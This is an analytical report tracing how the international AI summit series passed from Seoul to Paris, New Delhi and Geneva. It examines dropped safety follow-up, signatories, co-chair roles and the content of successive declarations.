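Governments did worse with their own target. The Paris statement contains none of the proposals on severe-risk thresholds that ministers at Seoul had hoped to have ready by then, and it does not explain their absence. This has attracted less notice than the companies' lapse, perhaps because nobody tracked what ministers had promised. The scientific report, the third piece of work due by Paris, came out on time.

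### From "clear monitoring" to "note"

The French at first intended to write follow-up into the summit's main text. In an early draft seen by the regulatory news service MLex, governments "committed to a clear monitoring of the progress achieved on the voluntary commitments" from Bletchley and Seoul. In the final version they only "note the voluntary commitments launched there" (Hersey, 2025, *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, MLex).

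The difference is considerable, since governments can note something without acting on it. The draft was also stronger than the government texts from Seoul, which contain no promise to monitor the companies. The quoted sentence does not make clear who would have done the monitoring, and without a secretariat the task would probably have fallen to the next host.

The organisers weakened the wording before the summit opened, so the speeches in Paris cannot explain the change. Officials in Brussels sent the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) to EU member states on 7 February, three days before the opening. It already had the word "note" and was ready for adoption except for the number of countries.

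It is not publicly known who asked for it. The new US administration, in office since 20 January, could have objected during the negotiations. Companies also had reason to prefer the weaker version. Most of the invited countries had not been at Bletchley or Seoul and may not have wanted to commit to monitoring promises they had no part in obtaining.

Safety takes up one of the statement's six paragraphs. Governments commended the two earlier summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and promised to keep addressing risks to information integrity. That promise revived the concern with disinformation that the Seoul texts had left out. But the statement doesn't mention chemical or biological weapons or models that escape human oversight, the two dangers ministers had named at Seoul. It also omits the network of AI safety institutes, as Hersey pointed out.

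Most of the concrete announcements came from other themes. These announcements included the public interest platform, the network of observatories on jobs, and an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency.

### Who signed, and who refused

Counts of the Paris statement's signatories vary. ThePrint, an Indian news site, gave 58 countries plus the European Union and the African Union, while Climate Action gave 61 countries plus the same two bodies. Signatures added after the first list would explain the gap. By either count, the statement has about twice as many signatories as the Bletchley Declaration. China signed, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, and South Korea appears to have signed too.

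The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the summit statement, for what CSIS called very different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned against "excessive regulation". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British security think tank RUSI, noted wide speculation that the statement's language on diversity and inclusivity had deterred the Americans.

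He also cited a report in The Times that Washington had insisted on a text that left out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. The statement does not mention existential risk, but the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada refers to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and includes sustainability among the main priorities. If The Times was right, the French refused at least part of what the Americans wanted and lost the American signature.

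Britain objected for nearly the opposite reason. A government spokesperson said Britain agreed with much of the declaration but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to Outlook India's *AI Action Summit 2025 Highlights*. Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

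Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, suggested reading Britain's refusal as a defence of the Bletchley legacy. That fits the spokesperson's words, but a government that wanted good relations with the new US administration also had a reason to stay out. The British did not mention the missing promise of monitoring, an obvious complaint for a government set on defending Seoul.

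As a co-host in Seoul, Britain could object to a draft before anyone else saw it. In Paris it was one of many guests who could comment and then choose whether to sign. It did not sign, and according to Ó hÉigeartaigh, neither did several other countries that had been part of the Bletchley process.

### Was safety dropped?

Many people who work on AI safety came away from Paris believing that the French had abandoned the subject. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the organisers had cut risk out rather than just given it a lower priority. He reported that participating organisations had hastily arranged their own sessions on security threats and company frameworks in hotels around the city, and that the new scientific report was discussed in a back room. Delegates heard in the opening address that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. Hersey, writing for a regulatory audience, also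 concluded that safety and regulation had become "fringe topics at best".

Safety did have a place in the Trust theme. In the press kit, the French called safety and security "central to trust" and listed serious risks from malicious use among the subjects to cover. They also planned a cybersecurity exercise for 250 to 300 specialists. Before the summit, GovAI described safety work as still a core component. Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action* described the theme as continuing the discussions from Bletchley and Seoul but no longer the central pillar.

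This reply is fairly convincing for the preparations. More than 20 governments and about 30 companies discussed these questions for months, which is more sustained work than the ministers' single afternoon at Seoul. It is much less convincing for the summit itself. The organisers had said Paris would be a chance to "take stock" of the companies' voluntary commitments, but Campos and Touzet report that the programme excluded follow-up from the companies that had promised frameworks. The two RUSI commentaries are by people who wanted the summits to concentrate on safety, and their disappointment shows, but they agree on what was on the programme, which is a matter of fact.

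So the French kept safety as a subject but dropped the follow-up. Dropping the follow-up matters more to what a handover carries forward, because a new host is entitled to choose its own themes, whereas only France could ask the companies for an account.

### What caused the break

France's own aims explain most of the redesign. The working groups started in the summer of 2024, months before the US election, and the final programme kept their five themes. When a committee member suggested to Bouverot that the word "efficient" in one session title echoed President Trump's new efficiency department, she answered that the organisers had chosen the titles long before.

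The new US administration, which took office on 20 January 2025, may explain some of what happened in the last three weeks before the summit. It had a reason to resist any wording that looked like supervision of American companies. The mood in Europe was also changing. During the summit, the European Commission said it was dropping its proposed AI Liability Directive, and its president promised to cut red tape. A host that wanted a strong text on safety would have found few allies in February 2025, whoever had organised the previous summit.

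Labour under Keir Starmer defeated Rishi Sunak's Conservatives in the British general election of 4 July 2024. The summits had been Sunak's initiative, so the new government had less reason to treat the commitments as its own achievement. But British interest in them continued, and the conference on the Seoul commitments took place four months after the election. Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". The change of government probably mattered more because the Seoul agenda lost a prominent advocate than because British policy changed.

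South Korea's political crisis came too late to affect the design of the Paris summit. Yoon declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and the National Assembly impeached him on 14 December, which suspended him from office and left the country with an acting president and urgent problems at home. South Korea could hardly have led a campaign for the Seoul commitments in those weeks, but there is little sign that it had planned to. It had cared more about innovation and inclusivity than about thresholds, and the French programme included plenty of both.

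The effect of having no shared host is harder to judge, because there was no Paris summit co-hosted by Britain to compare with. It did not cause France to widen the agenda, since Korea had already widened it with Britain as co-host. It may have mattered more for the monitoring sentence and the review of the companies' promises. A British co-chair would have known about the weaker wording in time to object, and had an interest in a session on the frameworks.

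There are reasons to doubt even that, however. Britain co-chaired the Seoul summit but did not publish a review of what had become of the Bletchley commitments. Keeping Britain or South Korea as a co-chair in Paris would not have kept the same leaders, because Britain had changed government and South Korea's president had been suspended two months earlier. An overlap between hosts passes on a formal role, but an election or an impeachment can remove the people who made the role useful.

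### Paris on the four tests

Innovation and inclusivity, the two goals that the Seoul organisers had added, carried over to Paris better than safety did. "Inclusiveness" was the Paris organisers' watchword, and innovation had its own theme. Energy also carried over, but without acknowledgement. According to the Paris statement, governments discussed AI and energy "at a Summit for the first time", and Bouverot made a similar claim to the National Assembly. But ministers had already taken up AI's energy use at Seoul. The French may have meant that this was the first such discussion to include companies and civil society. If not, they forgot the Seoul discussion, a small lapse that a shared host might have prevented.

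The commitments with deadlines were only partly met. Ten of the sixteen companies produced a framework in time, but France did not publish an assessment of the frameworks. The governments did not publish their proposals on thresholds.

The governments cited Bletchley and Seoul in the Paris statement but did not review them. The nearest thing to a review came from the working group on global governance, whose members included 29 states. It surveyed governance initiatives, using what the organisations responsible for them reported about themselves. Singh and Verdier, the group's Indian and French chairs, explained in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the rapporteurs chose not to publish the survey because they had "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to verify" the entries. The rapporteurs instead left it with the group's members, the organisations concerned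 and UN officials, for use in later work. A permanent secretariat would normally check such self-reported claims. France had set up a temporary one for the summit, but its job was to organise the meeting and its communications.

Almost no staff carried over from Seoul to Paris. Bouverot and her five envoys were French appointees, and no British or Korean official had a named position in the organisation. The people who had chaired the Seoul meetings could not have helped much by then. Sunak was in opposition, Yoon was suspended, Michelle Donelan had lost her seat in the July election, and Lee Jong-ho had left the Korean science ministry in August.

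## Paris to New Delhi: India co-chairs, then hosts

The French government announced India's role as co-chair only 26 days before the Paris summit opened. After a cabinet meeting on 15 January 2025, the minister Clara Chappaz said the summit "will be co-chaired with India", according to Firstpost's *Modi, Macron, Musk & Trump* (2025). By then the working groups on the five French themes had been meeting since the previous summer. The European Commission had also presented a draft of the summit statement to EU member states on 14 January, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025).

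The two governments may have agreed on co-chairing earlier. Macron told a conference of French ambassadors on 11 January that Prime Minister Narendra Modi would attend, because France wanted "to forge a dialogue with all powers on AI". He did not mention co-chairing in the passage quoted in LatestLY's *MEA Confirms PM Modi's Participation at AI Summit in France* (2025). NDTV's *PM Modi to participate as co-chair at AI summit in France* reports that Randhir Jaiswal, the Indian foreign ministry's spokesman, later told a press briefing that Macron had invited Modi to co-chair and that India had accepted. Neither government appears to have published the date of the invitation.

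In their note of 4 February, EU officials still described the summit as organised by France and did not mention India. Three days later, the Council of the European Union circulated a copy of the statement with both countries in its heading.

Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, attributed the invitation to France's wider partnership with India. Modi had been guest of honor at France's Bastille Day in 2023, and Macron was chief guest at India's Republic Day in January 2024. The two countries' ministries had also signed an agreement on digital cooperation, including AI and high-performance computing. Neither government had yet announced that India would host the next summit, so it is unclear whether French officials saw co-chairing as preparation for hosting.

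### What India did in Paris

Most of India's visible role was ceremonial. Macron invited Modi to give the opening address at the leaders' session on 11 February, according to the Embassy of India in Paris (2025), and Modi also gave a concluding address. In the opening address, he called for collective standards to address AI's risks and build trust, but added that governance also meant promoting innovation and using it for the global good. He asked for wider access to AI, especially in the Global South, and for technology that serves people's needs. He also described the digital public infrastructure that India had built with open technology for its 1.4 billion citizens, and offered to share the experience. The speech already contained much of the programme for New Delhi a year later.

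The best evidence of substantive work is the group on global governance. Its chairs were Abhishek Singh, an official in India's IT ministry, and Henri Verdier, the French ambassador for digital affairs. They wrote that the group had met for seven months, so it probably started around July 2024, half a year before Chappaz's announcement. They did not say when Singh became chair. He may have chaired the group from the start, or France may have added him after India agreed to co-chair the summit.

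The group mapped the subjects that AI governance should cover. Its members agreed early on that "governance" need not mean regulation and could include codes of conduct, voluntary commitments and open standards. They also concluded that public infrastructure, open standards and skills matter as much for good governance as texts and commitments do. This conclusion fits India's years of promoting public digital infrastructure, but it is not clearly an Indian one, since France was also promoting open, public-interest AI. The members discussed how to make national standards and policies work together but reached no conclusion. Singh and Verdier went further than their group by writing that the variety of issues called for a system of AI governance, though they acknowledged that the members had not properly debated the question.

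India's influence on the rest of the summit is harder to find. French envoys led the work on all five themes, which were fixed before India's role as co-chair became public. India could have commented on the statement in the last weeks of drafting, as EU governments did, but there is no published evidence that it added any wording.

*Paris AI Action Summit*, by Shrivastava, a fellow at the think tank ORF America, credits India with proposing an "AI foundation" and a "Council for Sustainable AI". Indian officials claimed a smaller role. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, said in Paris that India had "supported the establishment" of the foundation and had "joined the coalition on sustainable AI", according to Odisha Bytes. *India-France AI Policy Roundtable*, a page from the Indian government's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, credits France with leading the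 coalition, together with the UN Environment Programme and the ITU.

Magzter's *French-Indian Tango over the Future of AI*, a commentary published on the eve of the leaders' session, described the two countries' joint presence as "more than just symbolic". That seems only barely right, because India helped lead one of five working groups, a much smaller share of the work than Britain took on as co-host at Seoul.

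### How India became the next host

Modi told the leaders in the Grand Palais that India would "be happy to host the next AI summit", and Macron's office confirmed the choice the same day. Krishnan told reporters that the summit would take place "later this year", but the Indian government held it in February 2026, a year after Paris.

The Paris statement does not name India as the next host. The organisers had finished the text a week before Modi spoke, so it could hardly have included his offer unless the two governments had wanted to announce it beforehand. India's claim to host therefore depended on his speech and a French confirmation, much as South Korea's and France's had depended on a British announcement at Bletchley. Even close observers missed the offer, and Ray wrote in her commentary on the summit that nobody had yet announced the next host.

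The title of India's summit was also undecided. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with AI companies and civil society groups, noted in *The AI Action Summit* that India would hold the next summit, "adjective to be determined". It also asked how the organisers would make that summit build on the previous three.

France published nothing for India like the list of eight policies that Britain had left for its successors after Bletchley. The closest equivalent is the end of Singh and Verdier's statement, which called for continued work on AI governance "in future summits". Singh was an official in the Indian ministry that would organise the next summit.

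### Seven working groups, one of them with France

India named its meeting the AI Impact Summit. It based the programme on three "Sutras", or guiding principles (People, Planet and Progress), and seven "Chakras", or working groups. The Free Press Journal's *'India AI Impact Summit 2026' To Focus On 7 Chakras* (2026) quoted an official statement that the groups would turn the Sutras into concrete areas of action. More than 100 countries were to take part.

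France was "country co-chair" of one of the seven working groups, alongside Pankaj Agarwal, the top civil servant in India's power ministry, according to IndiaAI's *Resilience, Innovation, & Efficiency Working Group*. The group's subject was AI that uses fewer resources. Its Indian organisers described the energy and water needs of large models as both an environmental problem and a barrier for poorer countries, and argued that efficiency should be a basis for innovation.

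India and France each co-chaired one working group at the other's summit. India also co-chaired the Paris summit as a whole, but France did not co-chair the New Delhi summit.

The French took part in the preparations in other ways. A high-level French team visited Delhi in 2025 to discuss the coming summit, among other subjects (StratNews Global, *India-France Review Ties, Firm Up Agenda For Key AI Summit*). On 7 November, Anne Bouverot, who had organised the Paris summit, co-chaired a meeting in Bengaluru with Amit Shukla of the Indian foreign ministry. The organisers called it "From Action to Impact", after the titles of the two summits. Participants discussed fairer access to AI infrastructure and how to depend less on global monopolies.

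France's development agency, AFD, then hosted a morning of talks with Indian and African partners in Paris on 28 January 2026. AFD's *Building Bridges through AI* (2026) says the talks were partly meant to support another Indian working group, on economic growth and social good. That winter, India also held a discussion on the politics of AI governance, described as a "major pre-summit engagement". NewsX's *High Level Discussion on the Evolving Politics of AI Governance* linked it to the two countries' co-chairing of the Paris summit.

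France co-chaired the summit's theme of resilience and efficiency, but only one of the eleven lead-up events that IndiaAI lists under that theme, the Bengaluru meeting, involved the French government. Indian universities, public bodies and companies arranged most of the others. Google used its event to announce a $15 billion AI hub in Andhra Pradesh.

### The New Delhi Declaration

Indian drafters had almost finished the declaration before the summit opened on 16 February. EU officials circulated a "revised" text on 10 February, in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). It differs from the final version only in small corrections and in lacking the list of countries. Three days later the officials circulated the text for endorsement, in the Council of the European Union's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026). Any argument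 about what to leave out must have taken place earlier, out of public view.

The final text, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026), has a section for each Chakra. Each section ends by noting or recognising one or more of the summit's voluntary products. The table sets these beside the closest Paris themes. The pairings are approximate because neither government published any.

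| Section of the declaration | Product | Nearest Paris theme |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Public interest AI |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, to help countries copy successful uses | Innovation and culture |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a store of tools, benchmarks and good practice | Trust in AI |
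| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | None |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging practices | Public interest AI |
| Human capital | Principles for reskilling, playbook on workforce development | Future of work |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles, playbook on AI infrastructure | None, though energy was a major Paris subject |
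| No section | None | Global governance |

The missing theme is governance, which India had helped to lead. Singh and Verdier had wanted future summits to continue that work, but the Indian government did not make it a Chakra, and the declaration includes nothing from their map. The governments instead wrote about cooperating "while respecting national sovereignty".

The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the declaration, while "safety" and "risk" do not occur. The Indian organisers had called one of the Chakras "Safe and Trusted AI", but the declaration's heading is "Secure and Trusted AI". Under it, governments noted only that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". This is weaker than the Paris statement, and much weaker than the Seoul ministers' statement on chemical and biological weapons and models that evade human control.

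Reported numbers of signatories differ because countries kept joining. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations on 21 February, the day India released the text. The embassy's list has 87 countries, with Bangladesh added, plus the European Union and the UN's agricultural development fund. Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the total to 91 signatories, according to Construction World's *More Countries Join New Delhi Declaration On AI Impact* (2026).

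The United States and the United Kingdom, which had refused to sign in Paris, signed this time. So did China, Russia, Iran and Israel. The signatories include every government that has hosted a summit or is due to host one.

India achieved this breadth by asking for very little. Daily Sabah noted that the declaration contained no concrete commitments. The American position in New Delhi helps to explain why. ThePrint reported that Michael Kratsios, the Trump administration's lead on technology, told a session on American AI exports that "we totally reject global governance of AI". A text with a section on global governance would probably have lost the American signature again. That may not be why India left the theme out, since the Indian government had its own doubts about heavy rules. In Paris, Krishnan had described India's policy as innovation first, with attention to possible harms.

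Britain's signature is harder to explain. A year earlier it had complained about the Paris statement's treatment of global governance and national security, and the New Delhi text is vaguer on both. Britain may have decided that a weak text was harmless, or that staying out twice would look like leaving the series it had started. Either way, its signature in New Delhi counts against the idea that it refused to sign in Paris mainly to defend the Bletchley legacy.

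### What the companies promised in New Delhi

The companies' promises were separate, as they had been at Seoul. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026), the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments were two voluntary undertakings. One was about understanding how people use AI, and the other appears to have been about how well AI works in different languages and cultures.

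The evidence for the second is indirect. Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum* praised the "Delhi Declaration" for its emphasis on real-world usage data and multilingual models. The governments' declaration covers neither, so the praise almost certainly refers to the companies' commitments.

These promises are useful, because data on actual use could show who benefits from AI, and companies still test their models mostly in English. But they do not continue the Seoul commitments on severe risk. The Indian government could have asked about the companies that still had no safety framework, or about the frameworks that had no conditions for halting development. However, no Indian company had signed the Seoul commitments, and the Paris text had only "noted" them, so India inherited a promise that France had already stopped pursuing.

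### What became of the Paris initiatives

The Paris summit's most expensive product was Current AI, a "public interest AI platform and incubator" that Macron launched with $400 million. Ray listed public and private backers in ten countries, including India. Shrivastava wrote that it aimed to raise $2.5 billion over five years to give people open access to data, software and tools. Indian newspapers often called it the "AI Foundation", as Oberoi did in *PM Modi, Macron co-chair AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). India also endorsed the summit's accompanying charter on public-interest AI, according to Inc42's *India To Host Next AI Action Summit* (2025).

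The New Delhi Declaration does not mention Current AI or the charter, although nine of the ten countries with backers signed it (Nigeria is the exception). India's Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI has a similar aim, access to basic AI resources for countries that lack them. But Current AI is a body with money to spend, while the Indian charter is a "voluntary and non-binding framework", so one is not a renaming of the other. Current AI could continue without the summit's endorsement, so its absence from the declaration means that India did not adopt it as summit business, not that it has failed.

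The Coalition for Sustainable AI is also missing. The working group that France co-chaired took up its subject, but with a different emphasis. Governments had put "sustainable" in the title of the Paris statement and wanted AI to do less harm to the environment, but the word does not appear in the New Delhi declaration. In New Delhi, governments recognised AI's demands on "energy, infrastructure, and natural resources" and recommended efficiency partly because cheaper systems would spread AI more widely. They did not mention climate, emissions or water, all of which the working group had raised on its own page.

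The wording that emerged could reflect the preferences of India, the United States or both. The Indian government cared about cost and access, so efficiency suited it better than environmental limits. The United States had wanted environmental impact kept out of the text, according to The Times's report on the Paris talks.

Only the India–France Declaration on Artificial Intelligence clearly continued from Paris to New Delhi. The two governments issued it on 12 February 2025, the day after the Paris summit, and it comes first in the Embassy of India in Paris' *List of Outcomes* (2025). NewsDrum's *India, France seek to ensure standards governing AI use reflect democratic values* (2025) reported that the two governments stressed the need for a framework to ensure that the design and development of AI respect human rights and serve the public interest.

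A year later, Macron and Modi recalled that declaration by name in PMIndia's *India France Joint Statement* (2026). They wrote that the New Delhi summit had "built on the progress made" in Paris, again endorsed open access to AI resources, and praised France's work as a co-chair of the group on efficiency. But this statement was between two governments, and the other 85 countries on the embassy's list signed a text with no such acknowledgement.

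The New Delhi Declaration does not mention any of the earlier summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, and refers only to "existing international and other initiatives". Leaders at Seoul had cited Bletchley, and governments in Paris had commended both, so this is the first main declaration in the series to leave out its predecessors. The draft of 10 February had already left them out.

### How much of the handover worked

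New Delhi kept more of Paris's themes than its Sanskrit vocabulary suggests. Access, skills, trust and energy all reappeared. The French had already sidelined safety and emphasised inclusion, so India went further in a direction Paris had chosen. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) exaggerates the change by crediting India with widening the focus from frontier risks to development, and by grouping Paris with Bletchley and Seoul as a summit that had emphasised safety guardrails. India did drop global governance, the theme on which its own official had worked.

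There is little to test on dated commitments, because governments set few deadlines in Paris. The Seoul deadline for company frameworks had passed, and India did not publish an account of the companies that missed it. No country was asked to report on what it had done with the Paris statement.

The nonprofit Partnership on AI did more. In Paris it had found that nobody had defined the basic functions of AI assurance, the independent checking of AI systems. It worked on the question with its partners for a year and published its report in New Delhi. After the summit it promised to track what governments and companies had agreed at all four summits and how far they had carried it out. It took on this work, which belongs to a secretariat, because no host had.

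The New Delhi declaration does not mention any earlier summit texts. The joint statement by Macron and Modi does, but it commits only France and India, which already knew those texts.

More people carried over from Paris to New Delhi than from Seoul to Paris. Modi had co-chaired the Paris summit, and Macron attended the one in New Delhi. Krishnan, who had spoken for India in Paris, and Singh, who had chaired a group there, both worked for the IT ministry that ran the New Delhi summit. Bouverot travelled to India twice, and gave a keynote in New Delhi about joint projects, open-source tools and sustainable AI, according to Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale*. The Indian organisers had every chance to know what Paris had produced, so forgetting cannot explain why so little of it appears in their declaration.

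### Did India continue the French agenda or use the platform for its own?

The case for continuity rests on the shared themes, the French co-chair of a working group and the series of joint events. Macron and Modi both endorsed this view, but they had reasons to, since each could take credit for the other's summit and their statement was part of an official visit in which they also raised the status of their partnership.

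The shared themes are weaker evidence of carry-over from Paris than they seem, because India did not need Paris to adopt them. Modi set out wider access, people-centred technology and public infrastructure in his opening address, before the summit had produced any outcome. India also had a practical interest in access to AI resources. In early 2025 it was in one of the lower tiers of an American scheme, since repealed by the Trump administration, that rationed exports of advanced AI chips. India would probably have chosen much the same programme without a role in Paris.

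The case for the platform is stronger. India gave its summit a new title, vocabulary and full set of products, and left the Paris institutions out of the text. It also used the event to attract money and attention, as France had done with its €109 billion. In *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, Nolan (2026) described New Delhi as the capital of the global AI debate for five days and reported a "$200 billion boost" along with the declaration. Ray anticipated this a year earlier, writing that India's co-chairing showed countries of the Global South to be "architects of the emerging AI order" and that a host's priorities decide how a summit turns out.

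Co-chairing still helped the series. It gave India an opportunity to offer to host the next summit, which kept the series going when nobody had announced any plans beyond Paris. It also gave Indian officials seven months of experience in an international working group, and may have kept France more involved in New Delhi than Britain or South Korea had been in Paris.

India did not, however, treat the Paris outcome as an obligation, even though it had co-chaired the summit. It had signed the Paris statement, joined the coalition and backed the Current AI foundation, but its government left all three out of its own declaration. American objections may account for part of that, although a passing mention of an earlier summit would have been easy to include, and the United States had signed texts at Bletchley and Seoul. France had the most to gain from a mention of Current AI and the coalition,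 but it endorsed the declaration without them.

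## New Delhi to Geneva: Switzerland hosts with the United Arab Emirates

Switzerland expressed interest in hosting a summit long before India had held its own. Albert Rösti, the minister in charge of communications, attended Bletchley and announced this interest in Paris in February 2025. On 25 June 2025 the Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, announced plans to hold a summit in Geneva in 2027. According to the Swiss government's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025), the Council assigned the preparations, including collaboration with India, to the foreign ministry (FDFA) and to DETEC, the department for the environment, transport, energy and communications.

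India's approval seems to have mattered. MLex's *Switzerland expresses interest in hosting 2027 global AI summit* (2025) reported that Swiss and Indian officials were discussing the procedural steps for an official announcement. According to the Swiss government's *AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss had secured the funding by 28 January 2026 but left "a final decision" to the Delhi summit, without saying who would make it. Hindustan Times' *Switzerland to host 2027 AI Summit in Geneva; UAE in 2028* reported that President Guy Parmelin announced the offer at the leaders' plenary on 19 February and that Modi later confirmed it. India had become host in much the same way a year earlier, when Modi offered to host and Macron's office confirmed it.

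Parmelin also announced that the United Arab Emirates would host after Switzerland, so the next two hosts were known at once for the first time since Bletchley. WAM, the Emirati state news agency, followed on 21 February with *UAE strengthens its global leadership as host of 2028 AI Summit* (2026). Neither government explained how the UAE was chosen.

In May, the Swiss communications office, OFCOM, told an online workshop that the UAE and Japan had both expressed interest in hosting future summits. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies and civil society groups that helped run the workshop, reported this in its post *Collective Stewardship* (2026). Its account makes the UAE's turn to host sound less certain than Parmelin had, although the organisers may just have summarised loosely.

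### Partner or co-chair

The two governments have described the UAE's role at Geneva differently. Parmelin said in New Delhi that Switzerland would work with the UAE "as a partner for the Geneva Summit", and BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* also reports that he used the word "partner". Two days later, WAM reported that the UAE "will co-chair the Summit alongside the Swiss Confederation".

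The Swiss government's written announcements do not call the UAE a co-host or co-chair. *President Parmelin meets Indian Prime Minister Modi in New Delhi* (2026), issued on the day of the announcement, mentions the UAE only in noting that Parmelin had met the Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi on the margins of the summit. It names DETEC and the FDFA as organisers of the Geneva summit. *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), published on 12 August, and the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), published two days later, do not mention the UAE. The Social Science Research Council's event listing, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, also names only the two Swiss departments as organisers.

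The UAE's title of co-chair therefore depends on the Emirati announcement. The Emirati government probably had Swiss agreement, because it made the claim at the summit where both countries had just presented their plans. The Swiss may see no need to advertise a co-chair. But when they call a country a "partner", they don't necessarily mean that it is a co-chair. When Parmelin returned to India in October, he called India "a key partner" for Geneva too, although India has no formal role in running the summit. He added that Switzerland was still "exploring how cooperation with key partners could be structured", according to The Tribune's *President Guy Parmelin hails India's leadership at AI Impact Summit 2026*. If the UAE was one of those partners, the two governments had not settled its duties eight months after WAM's report.

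The French precedent is a reason not to read too much into this, since France announced India's role as co-chair less than a month before the Paris summit and Geneva is still six months away. The Emirati government has had far more public notice than India had, and could use the time to join the preparations early.

Neither side has published what co-chairing involves in practice. Everyone with a named post in the preparations works for the Swiss government. DETEC leads, with help from the FDFA, the economics and research department and other agencies. The main officials include Thomas Schneider, vice-director of OFCOM, and Markus Reubi, the FDFA's project lead, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*.

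The Federal Council first assumed that existing budgets and sponsors would cover the summit without adding to federal spending. It now estimates that the main event will cost around 6 million Swiss francs, and it has not announced any Emirati contribution. It has promised that financial contributions will not influence the summit's "strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes". A co-chair would expect to influence all three, so the Swiss would need to keep any Emirati money separate from ordinary sponsorship.

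No draft text is public yet. Earlier hosts circulated their drafts in the last weeks before a summit, so the first sign of Emirati wording may not come until May 2027.

WAM's coverage suggests that the UAE would ask for inclusive growth, more transfer of knowledge, and help for developing countries to build their own capacity. Omar Al Olama, the Emirati minister for AI, spoke of building "bridges of cooperation" and speeding up the adoption of AI. These aims are closer to New Delhi's agenda than to the older work on severe risks. The UAE's Technology Innovation Institute was also one of the Seoul signatories that missed the deadline for a safety framework, so an Emirati co-chair would have little reason to suggest a session on who had kept that promise.

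### India's part in preparing Geneva

India's role was clearest before its own summit. In January 2026, while Switzerland was preparing its bid, the Federal Council reported "close collaboration with India". After the New Delhi summit, the relationship continued through diplomatic visits and one preparatory event.

Parmelin made a state visit to India from 5 October. At a joint press appearance with Modi, he praised India for amplifying voices from the Global South and said that Switzerland was "committed to ensuring continuity between the two summits and beyond". This is the most direct public promise of continuity that any incoming host has made to an outgoing one, but it was also a diplomatic courtesy, made during a visit mostly about trade, investment and defence. Modi replied in general terms that the two countries could promote responsible, inclusive and human-centric AI together, according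 to The Kashmir Monitor's *India, Switzerland deepen trade, defence ties*. Parmelin said that he looked forward to "India's participation in Geneva", which suggests that India will attend as a guest. The Swiss presidency changes hands every January, so Parmelin will no longer be president when the summit opens.

On 1 December, Indian and Swiss officials and researchers met at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru for a roundtable on "public and trustworthy AI infrastructure". The office of the Indian government's Principal Scientific Adviser organised it with Swissnex, the Swiss network for science and innovation abroad. Sudeep Srivastava, chief operating officer of the government's IndiaAI programme, co-chaired it with Lena Robra of Swissnex, according to Business News This Week's *India and Switzerland Explore Partnership*. The adviser's office called the meeting an official pre-summit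 event for Geneva, according to Prokerala's *India, Switzerland explore partnership on trustworthy AI infrastructure* (2026).

That label is fairly easy to get, because the Swiss have opened their "Road to Geneva" programme of preparatory events to outside organisers, who can announce events on the summit's website. A one-day conference on Swiss AI sovereignty on 10 November also had the official label, according to C4DT's *AI Sovereignty*, a page from the Center for Digital Trust at the Swiss university EPFL. The Bengaluru roundtable shows that both governments want to keep talking, but it does not give India a say in the summit's agenda or final text.

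The discussion in Bengaluru also focused more on the two countries' own strengths than on the results of the New Delhi summit. Parvinder Maini, the scientific secretary in the adviser's office, presented India's system for sharing personal data with consent and its experience with digital public infrastructure. Participants also talked about access to computing and the energy use of data centres, according to the Free Press Journal's *India & Switzerland Eye Stronger AI Ties* (2026), which lists the Swiss language model Apertus among Switzerland's possible contributions. They identified areas for joint projects, but the press reports mention no agreed project, budget or date.

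France had a little more than this at New Delhi, where it co-chaired a working group. Switzerland has published no comparable set of working groups, so it has no obvious post to offer India. It could still invite an Indian minister to chair a session, and it has six months to do so.

### What the Swiss plan to do

The Geneva AI Summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, an exhibition centre. Its name has no label like those of the earlier Safety, Action and Impact summits. Katharina Frey, a senior adviser at the Swiss foreign ministry, told ThePrint (*Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights*, 2026) that the organisers chose the name to fit Switzerland's neutrality. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Its two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. OFCOM says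 the framework is meant to leave room for new developments.

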